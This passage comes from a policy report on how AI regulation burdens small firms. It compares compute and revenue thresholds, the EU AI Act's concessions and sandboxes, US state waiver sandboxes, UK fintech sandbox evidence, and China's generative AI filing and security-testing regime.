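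The evidence on lags comes from general-purpose models, where a rich firm has usually reached new capabilities first, so it is of little use for judging the specialized models Newsom warned about. A model trained only on biological data might cost little to train, and there might be no earlier closed model from which to anticipate its dangers. Still, Newsom did not insist on covering small developers, and a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which exempts them from most of its duties.

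### Ways to cover cheap models, and what they cost small firms

To cover capable models that cost little to train, the EU lets the Commission designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. Its developer then takes on the full set of duties. Most startups would never pay anything, but the few that did could face a large bill they hadn't planned for, which may worry investors. The Commission also needs evidence that a model is dangerous, and for an open-weight model that evidence may arrive only after release, when the developer can no longer recall the copies.

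New York's legislators tried to target a specific technique instead. According to CSIS, an earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models if their compute had cost at least $5 million, probably because of R1. The final text has no such clause. The clause would have put little burden on small firms, since the student model in the earlier example cost only $83,000 to train, but that model would have been exempt however dangerous it was. The clause also would not have covered capable models built in other ways, possibly including R1 itself. CSIS calls R1 a distilled model, but its training relied heavily on reinforcement learning.

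Michigan's pending bill, H.B. 4668, would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on compute for one model and more than $100 million on compute for all its models over the previous 12 months. DeepSeek-V3's final training run just exceeds the first threshold, and whether DeepSeek meets the second would depend on its other spending. A startup that spends $6 million in all would be exempt, but one that spends $110 million on compute would be covered even if it has no revenue, and would have to pay for the outside audits the bill requires.

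Measuring a year's spending makes sense because firms buy much of the compute for a model months before its release. Epoch AI accounts for this delay by matching a firm's research spending to the models it releases a quarter later. But the $5 million threshold has the same weakness as SB 1047's cost test. If chips became 30% cheaper, a training run like DeepSeek-V3's would cost $3.9 million and fall below it.

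California considered a slower procedure. A provision that legislators later dropped from SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to them after finding that poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The report would have included a proposal, but only a new law could have extended the large-developer duties to those firms. In the meantime, small developers would have paid nothing and could have argued their case. However, AISI found that open models trail by four to seven months in hacking, and passing a law could easily take longer than that.

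A capability trigger would apply the law to any model with a specified dangerous ability, regardless of what the model cost to train. This meets Newsom's objection most directly, but it could be the most expensive option for small firms, because a developer has to test a model to learn whether the law covers it. The Future Society put the cost of an outside evaluation at €101,000 to €410,000. That is about 4% to 16% of startup S's $3 million annual revenue, and S would have to pay it even if the model turned out to be harmless.

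Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability trigger would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. They also doubt that anyone can yet define such abilities precisely enough for a statute, or measure them reliably while a model is in training. Governments could remove some of the cost and the bad incentive by running the tests themselves, as AISI and CAISI already do for some open-weight models. But governments would need access to a new open-weight model before its release for the results to come in time.

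Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate whole companies. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company's duties could extend to everything it does, including its work on small models like o1-mini, its protection of secret algorithms and its internal use of models. Legislators wouldn't have to define training compute or decide when an updated model counts as new. A company might try to split itself up to stay below $1 billion, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this, as they do in banking and labor law, because so few firms are near the frontier.

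Company-wide regulation is the cheapest of these options for small firms, which would have no duties under it. But it does almost nothing about dangerous models that are cheap to train, as Ball and Ramakrishnan admit. If such models became common, they write, "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate them. They consider strict controls on who may possess or use a powerful model, but see a serious threat to personal liberty and doubt that the controls would work without close international cooperation. They most confidently support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks. Taxpayers and the owners of power grids and hospitals, rather than AI startups, would presumably pay most of that cost.

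## Reduced duties and regulatory sandboxes for small firms

Lawmakers can make a duty cheaper for small firms to meet instead of exempting them from it. The EU does this for high-risk systems, since a faulty CV screener can turn away qualified applicants whatever the size of the firm that built it. Some of the relief applies automatically to every firm below a certain size. The rest comes through regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision, and directly benefits only the firms that get a place.

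### Concessions by size in the EU

The AI Act of 2024 made concessions mainly to SMEs, which have fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a "digital omnibus" package meant to simplify the EU's technology laws, amended the act with effect from July 27, 2026. It added a category called small mid-caps, for firms that exceed the SME limits but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

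ACT had lobbied for this, arguing that its members would outgrow the SME definition long before they had the compliance staff of a large platform. The American wage data support the argument, since firms with around 500 employees spent the largest share of their wages on compliance.

| Concession | SME | Small mid-cap | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes | No |
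| Simplified version of some quality-management duties | Yes, if independent | No | No |
| Reduced fees for outside assessment | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower | Same as for an SME | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
| Maximum fine for a prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is lower | €35 million or 7%, whichever is higher | Same as for a mid-cap |
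| Priority in national sandboxes | Yes | No | No |
| Priority in an EU-level sandbox | Yes | Yes | No |

The quality-management concession could save the most money, because a quality system is the largest item in the European cost estimates. The concession used to cover only firms with fewer than ten employees, but the omnibus extended it to all SMEs. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on which parts of the system a firm may simplify. If simplification halved the cost of setting up a system, a firm with 50 employees would save roughly €72,000 to €124,000 in its first year, based on the 2021 estimates. The saving may be much smaller, because the guidelines can't lower the level of protection or excuse a firm from the requirements for the product itself.

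An SME also loses this concession if it has a "partner" or "linked" enterprise. Under the EU's definition, a company that owns 25% of a startup is normally its partner, with exceptions for investors such as venture capital funds and universities. A startup that sells a quarter of its shares to a large technology company could therefore lose the concession even if still tiny.

Mid-caps have to rely on a vaguer rule that quality management be "proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation", but they can use the simplified documentation form. The outside bodies that certify some high-risk products must accept this form in place of the full version.

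The fee reduction helps fewer firms than it seems to. According to the European Commission's *Article 62* page, fees for conformity assessment must fall in proportion to a firm's size and market, but the act sets no percentage. Most stand-alone high-risk systems don't need an outside assessment. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as facial recognition may need one, so the maker of a CV screener has no fee to reduce. A startup with an AI medical device is more likely to benefit.

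### Lower maximum fines

A firm with €3 million in revenue that breaks the high-risk rules faces a maximum fine of €90,000. Without the concession, the maximum would be €15 million, or five years' revenue. The concession avoids a problem with the GDPR, whose maximum fine is larger relative to revenue for a small firm than for a large one. Read literally, the concession would mean that a startup with no revenue faces a maximum fine of zero, although the authorities could still order it to withdraw its product.

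The lower maximum fines also create cliffs. A mid-cap with a turnover of €150 million can be fined up to €4.5 million for breaking the high-risk rules, but the maximum jumps to €15 million if the firm outgrows the category. For prohibited practices, such as using AI to manipulate people in harmful ways, the jump comes earlier. An SME with a turnover of €50 million faces a fine of at most €3.5 million, while a slightly larger firm faces up to €35 million. Few companies plan to break the law, so these cliffs probably affect decisions about growth less than a recurring cost would.

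Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists "tailored penalty caps" among the benefits for mid-caps, but the caps apply only to less serious violations. Financial law uses a different definition of a mid-cap. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid cap companies* (2026) reports that negotiators provisionally agreed in June 2026 on a limit of 1,000 employees for several other EU laws. A company with 800 employees could therefore be a mid-cap when it issues shares and a large company when it sells a high-risk AI system.

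None of these maximums helps a small developer of general-purpose models. The act sets a separate penalty for those models of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, with no exception for SMEs. The preamble calls for simplified ways for SMEs to comply, but the safety chapter of the Code of Practice offers them little more than the option of contacting the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The office may provide small signatories with support or resources.

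### Relief for firms of every size

For now, the largest saving in the omnibus comes from postponing the high-risk duties, by 16 months for stand-alone systems (to December 2027) and by a year for embedded ones (to August 2028). The European Union gave late technical standards as a main reason, and acknowledged that the compliance burden had been heavier than expected. The delay helps a small firm more than a large one if the small firm can then follow a finished standard instead of paying a consultant to work out what the law requires.

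The transition also favors firms that already have a product. A company that lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can keep selling that type without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A company that launches a CV screener in November 2027 could therefore avoid costs that a rival launching in January 2028 must pay. The advantage is limited because few AI products stay unchanged for long, and suppliers to public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

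The omnibus may also help startups that adapt other firms' systems. A startup that turns an existing system into a high-risk product takes over legal responsibility for that product. The omnibus spells out what the original provider must then supply: adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations, and technical access for testing. An authority can now fine a provider that refuses. But a provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If the big suppliers all do so, their small customers will have to do more of the testing themselves.

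The omnibus also eased two minor duties. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, whereas before they had to ensure a sufficient level of it. If a firm's product falls in a listed area such as hiring but the firm concludes that it is not high-risk, the firm can now register it with less information.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, offers small firms mostly public support and light penalties. It tells the government to give them priority in its support programs. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the science ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. For startup S, with revenue of $3 million, the maximum would be 0.7% of revenue, less than a quarter of the EU's 3%. The same fine would be negligible for incumbent L, so the low maximum protects small firms but does little to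 deter large ones.

### From application to exit report

The AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The omnibus postponed the deadline by a year, to August 2, 2027.

Suppose a startup has built a CV screener and isn't sure how to show that it treats older applicants fairly. The startup applies to the national authority for a place in its regulatory sandbox, perhaps together with an employer that wants to use the product. The authority must use transparent and fair criteria and answer within three months, according to the European Commission's *Article 58*. Under the Commission's draft of the detailed rules, SMEs would take part for free, while larger companies could be charged, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

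The startup and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan that sets a time limit, the tests to run and the precautions to take. If the startup wants to try the screener on real applicants, the plan must also cover that trial. For example, they might agree to compare the screener's scores with those of human recruiters for three months, while a person makes every hiring decision.

During the tests, officials explain what the law requires and help look for risks. They can suspend the tests, or end the startup's participation, if they find a serious danger that nobody can reduce. The data protection authority takes part when a project uses personal data. The act relaxes one rule here by letting some public-interest projects, in fields such as health, reuse personal data collected for another purpose, though a CV screener probably wouldn't qualify.

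At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the startup did and learned, and gives written proof of the completed work on request. Under the amended article, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, regulators and certifiers must take these documents "positively into account" and speed up their assessment "to a reasonable extent". The startup still has to go through the normal assessment before it sells the product.

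The legal protection is also limited. If the startup follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, the authorities can't fine it for violating the AI Act. It also can't be fined under other laws, such as the GDPR, if the regulator responsible for that law was actively involved and gave guidance. But the startup remains liable for damage to third parties, so an applicant harmed by the trial could still sue.

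This immunity has limited value because the AI Act mostly doesn't apply to laboratory tests of an unreleased product. It matters mainly in trials on real people and where the privacy regulator takes part, since GDPR fines can be large. Once the product is on sale, the article doesn't protect the startup from fines for later violations.

A firm can also test some high-risk systems in real conditions without joining a sandbox. The omnibus extended this option beyond the listed uses to products such as medical devices. The firm needs a testing plan and has to meet several safeguards. It doesn't have to compete for a place, but it gets no advice from officials and no exit report.

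### Advice or exemption

There are two kinds of regulatory sandbox. In an advisory sandbox, the rules stay in force and the regulator explains how to meet them. In a waiver sandbox, the government suspends some rules during the test.

The EU's AI sandboxes are mainly advisory. FARI, an AI institute in Brussels, notes that the AI Act doesn't explicitly allow exemptions from its requirements but offers flexibility by limiting fines. Supporters present the advisory role as a strength. Hidalgo (2026), of the Spanish trade association Adigital, writes in *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita* that a sandbox improves guidance without relaxing the rules. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*, expect participants to gain legal certainty and paperwork that speeds up their assessments.

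On December 4, 2026, EU governments agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all fields. Under these principles, a sandbox can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the proposal behind the agreement as non-binding. A non-binding text can't override the AI Act, so the agreement doesn't let AI sandboxes exempt firms from the Act's requirements.

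American states have gone further. Utah's AI office, created in 2024, can agree to reduce a company's fines or give it time to correct a violation before any penalty. In January 2026 the state announced that the startup Doctronic could use AI to renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Texas has had a sandbox since January 1, 2026, in which a company can test a product for up to 36 months. The state's attorney general can't punish the company for breaking a law that the program has waived, but the prohibitions in Texas's AI act still apply. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan supports sandboxes across the country, according to IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes*.

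A waiver helps most when a firm's product would otherwise be illegal. Advice would not have let Doctronic renew prescriptions if the law required a doctor for each renewal. Advice is more useful than a waiver when a product is probably legal but nobody knows what proof a regulator will accept. PerceptIn faced this uncertainty in Europe, where a safety plan it had expected to finish in 20 working days took 400.

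The two kinds also put the risk on different people. An advisory sandbox that works badly wastes some of the startup's time, but patients may be harmed if a waiver removes a rule that was protecting them. Utah tried to limit this danger by requiring doctors to check the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drugs. A state can waive only its own laws, so a company in the Utah or Texas scheme still has to obey federal law and the laws of every other state where it sells.

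### Evidence from British finance

Regulatory sandboxes took hold in British financial regulation, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened one in 2016. A firm may get individual guidance, a restricted license for its test or, in some cases, a waiver of the FCA's own rules. In the first two rounds, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 ran a test. The FCA reported in 2017 that about 90% of the firms in the first round had continued toward a wider launch.

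That percentage can't show how much the sandbox helped. The FCA chose firms that had an innovative product and were ready to test it, and many of them would probably have reached the market anyway.

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) compares firms' fundraising before and after they entered a regulatory sandbox with that of firms that hadn't entered. Entry increased the amount of capital raised by about 15% and made a firm about 50% more likely to raise any (for example, a 15% chance instead of 10%). Participants were also more likely to survive and took out more patents.

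To check the result, the economists compared participants with similar firms that never took part, and firms in the early rounds with firms that entered later. The second comparison is more convincing because the FCA eventually chose both groups. But it can't rule out that firms apply when their product is nearly ready, which is also when they look for investors. The study also doesn't show whether total investment grew or investors only moved money from other startups to the ones in the sandbox.

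Part of the effect may carry over to AI. Cornelli and colleagues found signs that the sandbox lowered regulatory costs and gave investors information about firms they couldn't easily judge. An AI startup that is unknown to investors or hospitals could benefit from a regulator's scrutiny in the same way. But many financial firms can't operate without a license, so a sandbox that helps them get one is very valuable. The maker of a CV screener needs no license, so a sandbox would probably boost its funding less.

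### Results of the AI schemes

AI sandboxes have so far been small, and most have published descriptions of projects rather than measurements of their effects. Norway's data protection authority started one of the first in 2021. It accepted four of 25 applications in its first round, and projects usually last three to six months. The scheme gives advice on privacy law and grants no exemptions, though the authority generally doesn't punish participants for problems that arise during development. The UK's medicines regulator admitted five products to the pilot of its AI Airlock, an advisory scheme for medical AI that began in 2024.

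Spain is furthest ahead in testing products against the AI Act. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Spanish sandbox opened in 2025 and began with 12 high-risk systems. Marcelin also cites a count from August 2025, by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, of how far the EU's 27 countries had come: one had a running sandbox, five were setting one up, four said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. (These figures add up to 26.)

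Progress since then has been slow. When EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the deadline, only one country had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). *Unlocking Innovation* counts two because it includes a Danish scheme that focuses on data protection. By either count, more than 20 countries had none. Temporary pilots filled some of the gap. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes a European project called EUSAiR with room for up to 90 cases between October 2025 and June 2026, though that is its capacity, not the number of firms it helped.

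The new deadline also leaves some startups little time to use a sandbox. A startup that applies when a sandbox opens on August 2, 2027, may wait until November 2 for an answer. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start on December 2, so a startup making one would have one month to draw up a plan, test its product and obtain an exit report. Makers of embedded systems would have nine months. The postponement made the sandboxes more likely to exist before the duties start, but for many startups they will still come too late for a first product.

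Utah's agreements are too few and too recent to show whether participants do better than other startups, and the same is true of Texas. No one has good measurements of how much money firms save in any of the AI schemes. The closest estimate comes from a model by Pellegrino and colleagues, which forecasts that help from publicly backed innovation hubs would save a firm about €72,000. These hubs offer some of the same services as an advisory sandbox.

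### Who gets the help

Sandboxes have too few places to do much directly about the uneven burden of compliance. If all 27 countries ran a scheme as large as Spain's, together they would handle 324 systems at a time. Under the act, places should keep up with demand, but that depends on how many specialists each country hires. Marcelin warns that authorities may have unequal resources, and notes that countries had to design their sandboxes and train staff before the Commission had finished its rules.

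Taking part in a sandbox also uses a small firm's staff time, even when the place is free. If a project takes half of one employee's working hours for a year, that is 5% of the workforce in a startup of ten people. Renda and colleagues allowed €71,400, mostly one salary, for a year's upkeep of a quality system. At that rate, the employee's time would cost about €36,000, or half of the saving in the innovation-hub model. The World Bank, in a study of financial sandboxes that Marcelin cites, warned that extra administrative work and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

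The startups that most need a sandbox's help may be the least likely to get in. Writing a good application takes some knowledge of the law, and a regulator that wants its sandbox to succeed has reason to choose well-organized firms. The FCA required applicants to be ready to test. Claudio Novelli and colleagues, whose work Marcelin summarizes, suggest separate tracks for early- and late-stage products, since the two need different support. This would help beginners but require more staff.

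SMEs have priority in the national sandboxes. The omnibus gave mid-caps priority only in an EU-level sandbox that the AI Office may choose to set up, although ACT and Orrick both list priority access among the gains for mid-caps. The EU-level sandbox would be open to systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. Few mid-caps have either, so most would gain nothing from this priority.

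Close cooperation can also make a regulator too sympathetic to the firms it supervises, which economists call regulatory capture. An official who has spent six months helping a startup may be reluctant to conclude that its product is unsafe, especially if the authority will be judged by how many products reach the market. Countries might also compete for startups by running lenient sandboxes, and Marcelin reports the concern that companies will choose the less strict ones. Publishing the results would let outsiders check for both problems, but an exit report becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree. The authorities' annual reports are public, though they may contain much less detail.

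A sandbox may be most useful for the guidance it lets a regulator write for everyone else. After working with its first 12 systems, the Spanish authority published guidelines in December 2025 on how to comply with the AI Act. Startups that never applied can read them for free, which spreads some of the fixed cost of working out the law over many firms instead of leaving each to bear it alone. They also reduce the unfair advantage of the 12 companies that got individual advice.

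Developers who release weights have the least to gain from sandboxes. A sandbox covers a particular system for a limited time before it goes on the market. The supervisor's main power is to stop the test, which it can't do once thousands of people have downloaded the model. The protection from fines also covers only the participant, not someone who later builds a hiring tool from the weights. An open-weight developer could still use a sandbox to test its own product or to get advice before a release. But a university or volunteer group may have no product to enter, only a model that other people will turn into products without the group's knowledge.

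## China's filing and security assessment regime

China's rules on generative AI contain no compute threshold or revenue test. They apply to any company that offers a service to the public in China, so a startup with twenty employees has the same basic duties as Alibaba. Officials can keep a service offline until they are satisfied with it. China is therefore the best available example of a uniform duty on AI developers, although the duty is mostly to control content.

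### Which services must file

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, archived in AGORA, cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A university group can therefore train and study a chatbot without filing anything, as long as it doesn't offer the chatbot to the public.

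Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* reports that regulators generally apply this to any public-facing generative AI product. Its pseudonymous author, Bit Wise, a contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 who had guided companies through the process. The requirement covers chatbots and image generators, whether people reach them through an app or a programming interface (API). The boundary is vague, and some people in the industry reported that regulators had included products meant only for business customers.

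### Two filings

Most companies start with an algorithm filing, a procedure that dates from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The company describes its service and algorithm to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and attaches a self-assessment. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" extended the procedure to AI-generated content. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's survey of the rules, explains that the deep synthesis rules apply both to companies that offer a service and to those that supply the technology behind it. Baidu filed its ERNIE model in both roles, once for its consumer app and once for products it sells to businesses. The lawyers described algorithm filing as largely a formality.

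The second filing is specific to generative AI and much harder. It grew out of regulators' practice rather than the text of the measures, but Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, treat "dual filing" as an established requirement. It has four main steps:

1. The company tests its model and writes a security self-assessment. It submits this with its user agreement, its rules for the people who label data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
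2. The company gives the provincial office of the CAC test accounts, so that officials can try the model before launch.
3. If the officials are unhappy with the model's answers, the company adjusts it and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.
4. The national CAC completes the filing and adds the service to a list that it now updates every two months.

Some of the lawyers said that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said that the offices only forward the documents to the national office. Practice may differ between provinces. According to a page by the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions, a weak source, every applicant consults the provincial office informally before applying. If that is right, firms that already know the officials have an advantage that doesn't appear in the written rules.

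Scholars have disagreed about whether the regime is a registration or a licensing system. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who observed that many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for the second filing. A company can't formally fail, but it can spend a long time revising its model, and a startup may run out of money before its filing is accepted.

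### What the self-assessment involves

The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation from a research center at Georgetown University, lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern illegal or politically forbidden content, including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information.
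- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health.
- Five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement and the disclosure of trade secrets.
- Seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy, reputation and physical or mental health.
- Two, inaccuracy and unreliability, concern services with higher safety needs, such as medical or financial information.

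A developer must sample each source of training data before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer can't use that source. It must then filter all the data and test both the data and the finished model:

| Test | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
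| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 in the bank; 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 in the bank; 300 tested | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 in the bank; 300 tested | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse every question on a topic such as Chinese history. The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before filtering, so a developer can't meet it with a keyword filter alone. The developer must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updating it weekly and the question banks monthly.

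The standard is formally a recommendation, but in practice it is closer to a minimum. Developers run the tests themselves. Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that NetEase, which sells compliance services, has said provincial offices often demand more than the standard does. NetEase advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. But a Beijing tech worker described companies that could use forbidden training data and hide it from regulators. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

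Most of this work is a fixed cost. If writing a test question takes five minutes and checking an item or an answer by hand takes two, the three question banks take 250 hours and the manual checks of a text-only service take 187. At $50 an hour, those 437 hours cost about $22,000, which is 0.7% of startup S's annual revenue of $3 million and almost nothing for incumbent L. With 10,000 questions in the main bank, the total would be about $55,000. These estimates exclude data filtering, retraining, legal advice and regular updates, which are probably more expensive. Adding images or another language also requires more questions, regardless of how many customers the service has.

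One duty does grow with use. A company must employ staff to monitor the service, and their number must suit its scale.

Large firms, including Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, helped draft the standard that sets these requirements, though DeepSeek, MiniMax and several smaller AI companies also took part.

### Content control and safety

Very little of this resembles the safety work in the American frontier laws. A technical document from February 2024 told developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. Bit Wise found that the draft national standard of May 2024 dropped this passage, and the final version, which lists 31 risks, doesn't restore it. The standard requires at least 50 questions on separatism in the question bank but sets no minimum for questions about making a virus more dangerous.

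The tests also give political and discriminatory content more weight than other harms. Each of the 17 risks in these two categories needs at least 50 questions, compared with 20 for each of the others, and only those 17 must be covered in the bank of questions that a model should refuse. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* likewise judged that controlling information was the government's top priority, with lighter upfront requirements for other risks.

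Some of the requirements cover safety or security in the ordinary sense, and a Western startup would recognize much of this as good practice. Developers must look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behavior), audit the code they use and watch for attempts to manipulate the model. They must also keep the computers that train the model separate from those that serve users. Services meant for children must let parents limit how long their children use them. Services in medicine, finance and critical infrastructure need protection that matches the risk.

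The Chinese experience is therefore useful for judging how mandatory review before launch affects small firms. It is not useful for estimating the cost of testing a frontier model, because writing test questions about separatism takes different staff from the virologists and security engineers needed for SB 53's risk assessments.

### Registration for apps built on a filed model

An app that directly calls a model someone else has filed only has to register with the local office. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* says the app then receives a launch number. AppInChina is a weak source because it sells help with these procedures, but the CAC draws the same distinction between filing and registration. The app must display the name of the model it uses and that model's filing number, or its own launch number.

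A startup can lose this easier route by changing the model. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a company needs the full filing if it fine-tunes a model or runs one on its own computers. A startup that fine-tunes a filed model to answer radiology questions would then have to build its own question banks, while a competitor that sends radiology questions to an unmodified model would not. The rules in California and the EU are less demanding for fine-tuners.

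The rules are less clear for a startup that downloads a model and runs it unchanged. AppInChina says self-hosted models need the full filing. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, instead groups unmodified local copies of open models with apps that call a model through an API, and counts both as deployments. The CAC's wording covers apps that call a filed model "through an API or other means", which could include a local copy. The lawyers' experience suggests that the answer may depend on the local office.

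The 2024 technical document required anyone building on a third party's foundation model to choose a filed one, which complicated the use of foreign models. The draft standard removed that requirement, and even before then, some Chinese lawyers thought a company could get a foreign model approved after enough fine-tuning. But an app still qualifies for the lighter registration only if its model has been filed, so a small firm has good reason to pick a Chinese supplier.

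### How many firms get through, and how long it takes

By October 31, 2026, companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The breakdown by year combines these totals with those in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026):

| Period | New filings | New registrations | Registrations as a share of both |
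|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | 302 | 105 | 26% |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 43% |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 520 | 51% |

Registrations through the lighter route have grown especially fast in recent months. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 46 new registrations in January and February 2026, but there were 224 in September and October.

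The CAC doesn't publish a breakdown by company size. Qian analyzed more than 6,000 records from this list and the separate algorithm registry up to November 2025 and found that private companies dominated both model development and deployment. State-owned firms played a smaller role, with three models from China Mobile, five from China Telecom and seven from the Inspur group. More than 80% of the activity was in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang.

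In April 2025, China's algorithm registry held 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies, according to Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*. That is an average of 1.6 tools per company, so at least two in five companies had only one. Many of these are probably small firms, but a bank or carmaker could also have registered just one tool.

The CAC lists only successful applications, so these figures don't show how many firms gave up. In May 2024 the Chinese outlet 36Kr counted 305 models, of which about 45% had completed filing. Some of the rest may never have been meant for the public, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305.

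Qian puts the usual wait at two to five months for a new model and two to three months for deploying an existing one. *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?*, a guide from another vendor, AppInChina, says the algorithm filing can take up to 40 working days, or about two months. A startup that finished one filing before starting the other might therefore wait up to seven months.

The wait may well cost more than the tests. A startup with no other product and expenses of $250,000 a month spends $1 million during a four-month review. Not all of this is wasted, since its engineers can keep improving the product, but the startup has to raise the money before it has any sales. An established firm can cover its expenses with revenue from its other products.

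The established firm may also wait less often. Qian found that the registry lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as a single entry, and that developers seldom refile for new versions. The standard requires them to repeat their own assessment after an important update, but it doesn't define "important". A company that filed its first model in 2023 can apparently release a much better one today without another long review, while a newcomer with a similar model has to wait for one.

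There is a lack of reliable public figures on what agents charge to handle a filing. Agents have little reason to publish a price before they know how many rounds of testing a filing will take.

### How small firms adapt

The growth in registrations suggests that many firms now avoid the full filing by building on someone else's model. This makes sense for a startup that only wants a chatbot in its shopping app, since the supplier has already paid for the tests. But the startup then depends on its supplier's prices and can't easily customize the model. The supplier may also be a competitor. Alibaba, for example, sells access to its models and runs its own AI services for shopping, food delivery and office work.

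A startup that wants its own model can instead pay lawyers or a compliance company. The standard also lets a developer hire an outside agency to run the tests, but almost nobody did in 2024. AppInChina warns that firms with foreign investors may find it harder to get approval.

Other firms may avoid offering products to the Chinese public. Bit Wise predicted that some would focus on business customers or launch abroad while waiting for approval. The AI company 01.AI moved from consumer products to business services in early 2025, mostly using DeepSeek's models. There is no good evidence that the filing rules caused this, and 01.AI had an obvious commercial reason to change course because it was now building its services on a rival's free model. Selling to businesses also doesn't guarantee an exemption, since regulators reportedly sometimes apply the rules to business products.

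Local governments offset part of the burden, and possibly all of it for some firms. Qian reports that dozens of cities pay a one-time reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Even the smallest reward exceeds the $55,000 estimate for a large set of tests, although it might not cover months of delay. Qian suspects that some companies file mainly to collect the money, which is another reason not to treat the number of filings as a measure of how easy the process is.

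Other subsidies lower the price of computing and AI services. Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) offers vouchers for renting computing power, using other companies' models and buying training data, and gives priority to one-person companies, among others. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area refunds up to half of what an organization spends on a model service, to a maximum of 5 million yuan, but only if the model has completed national filing (*2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南*). This helps customers and established suppliers, but a new developer still waiting for approval has to compete with filed models that customers can get for as little as half price.

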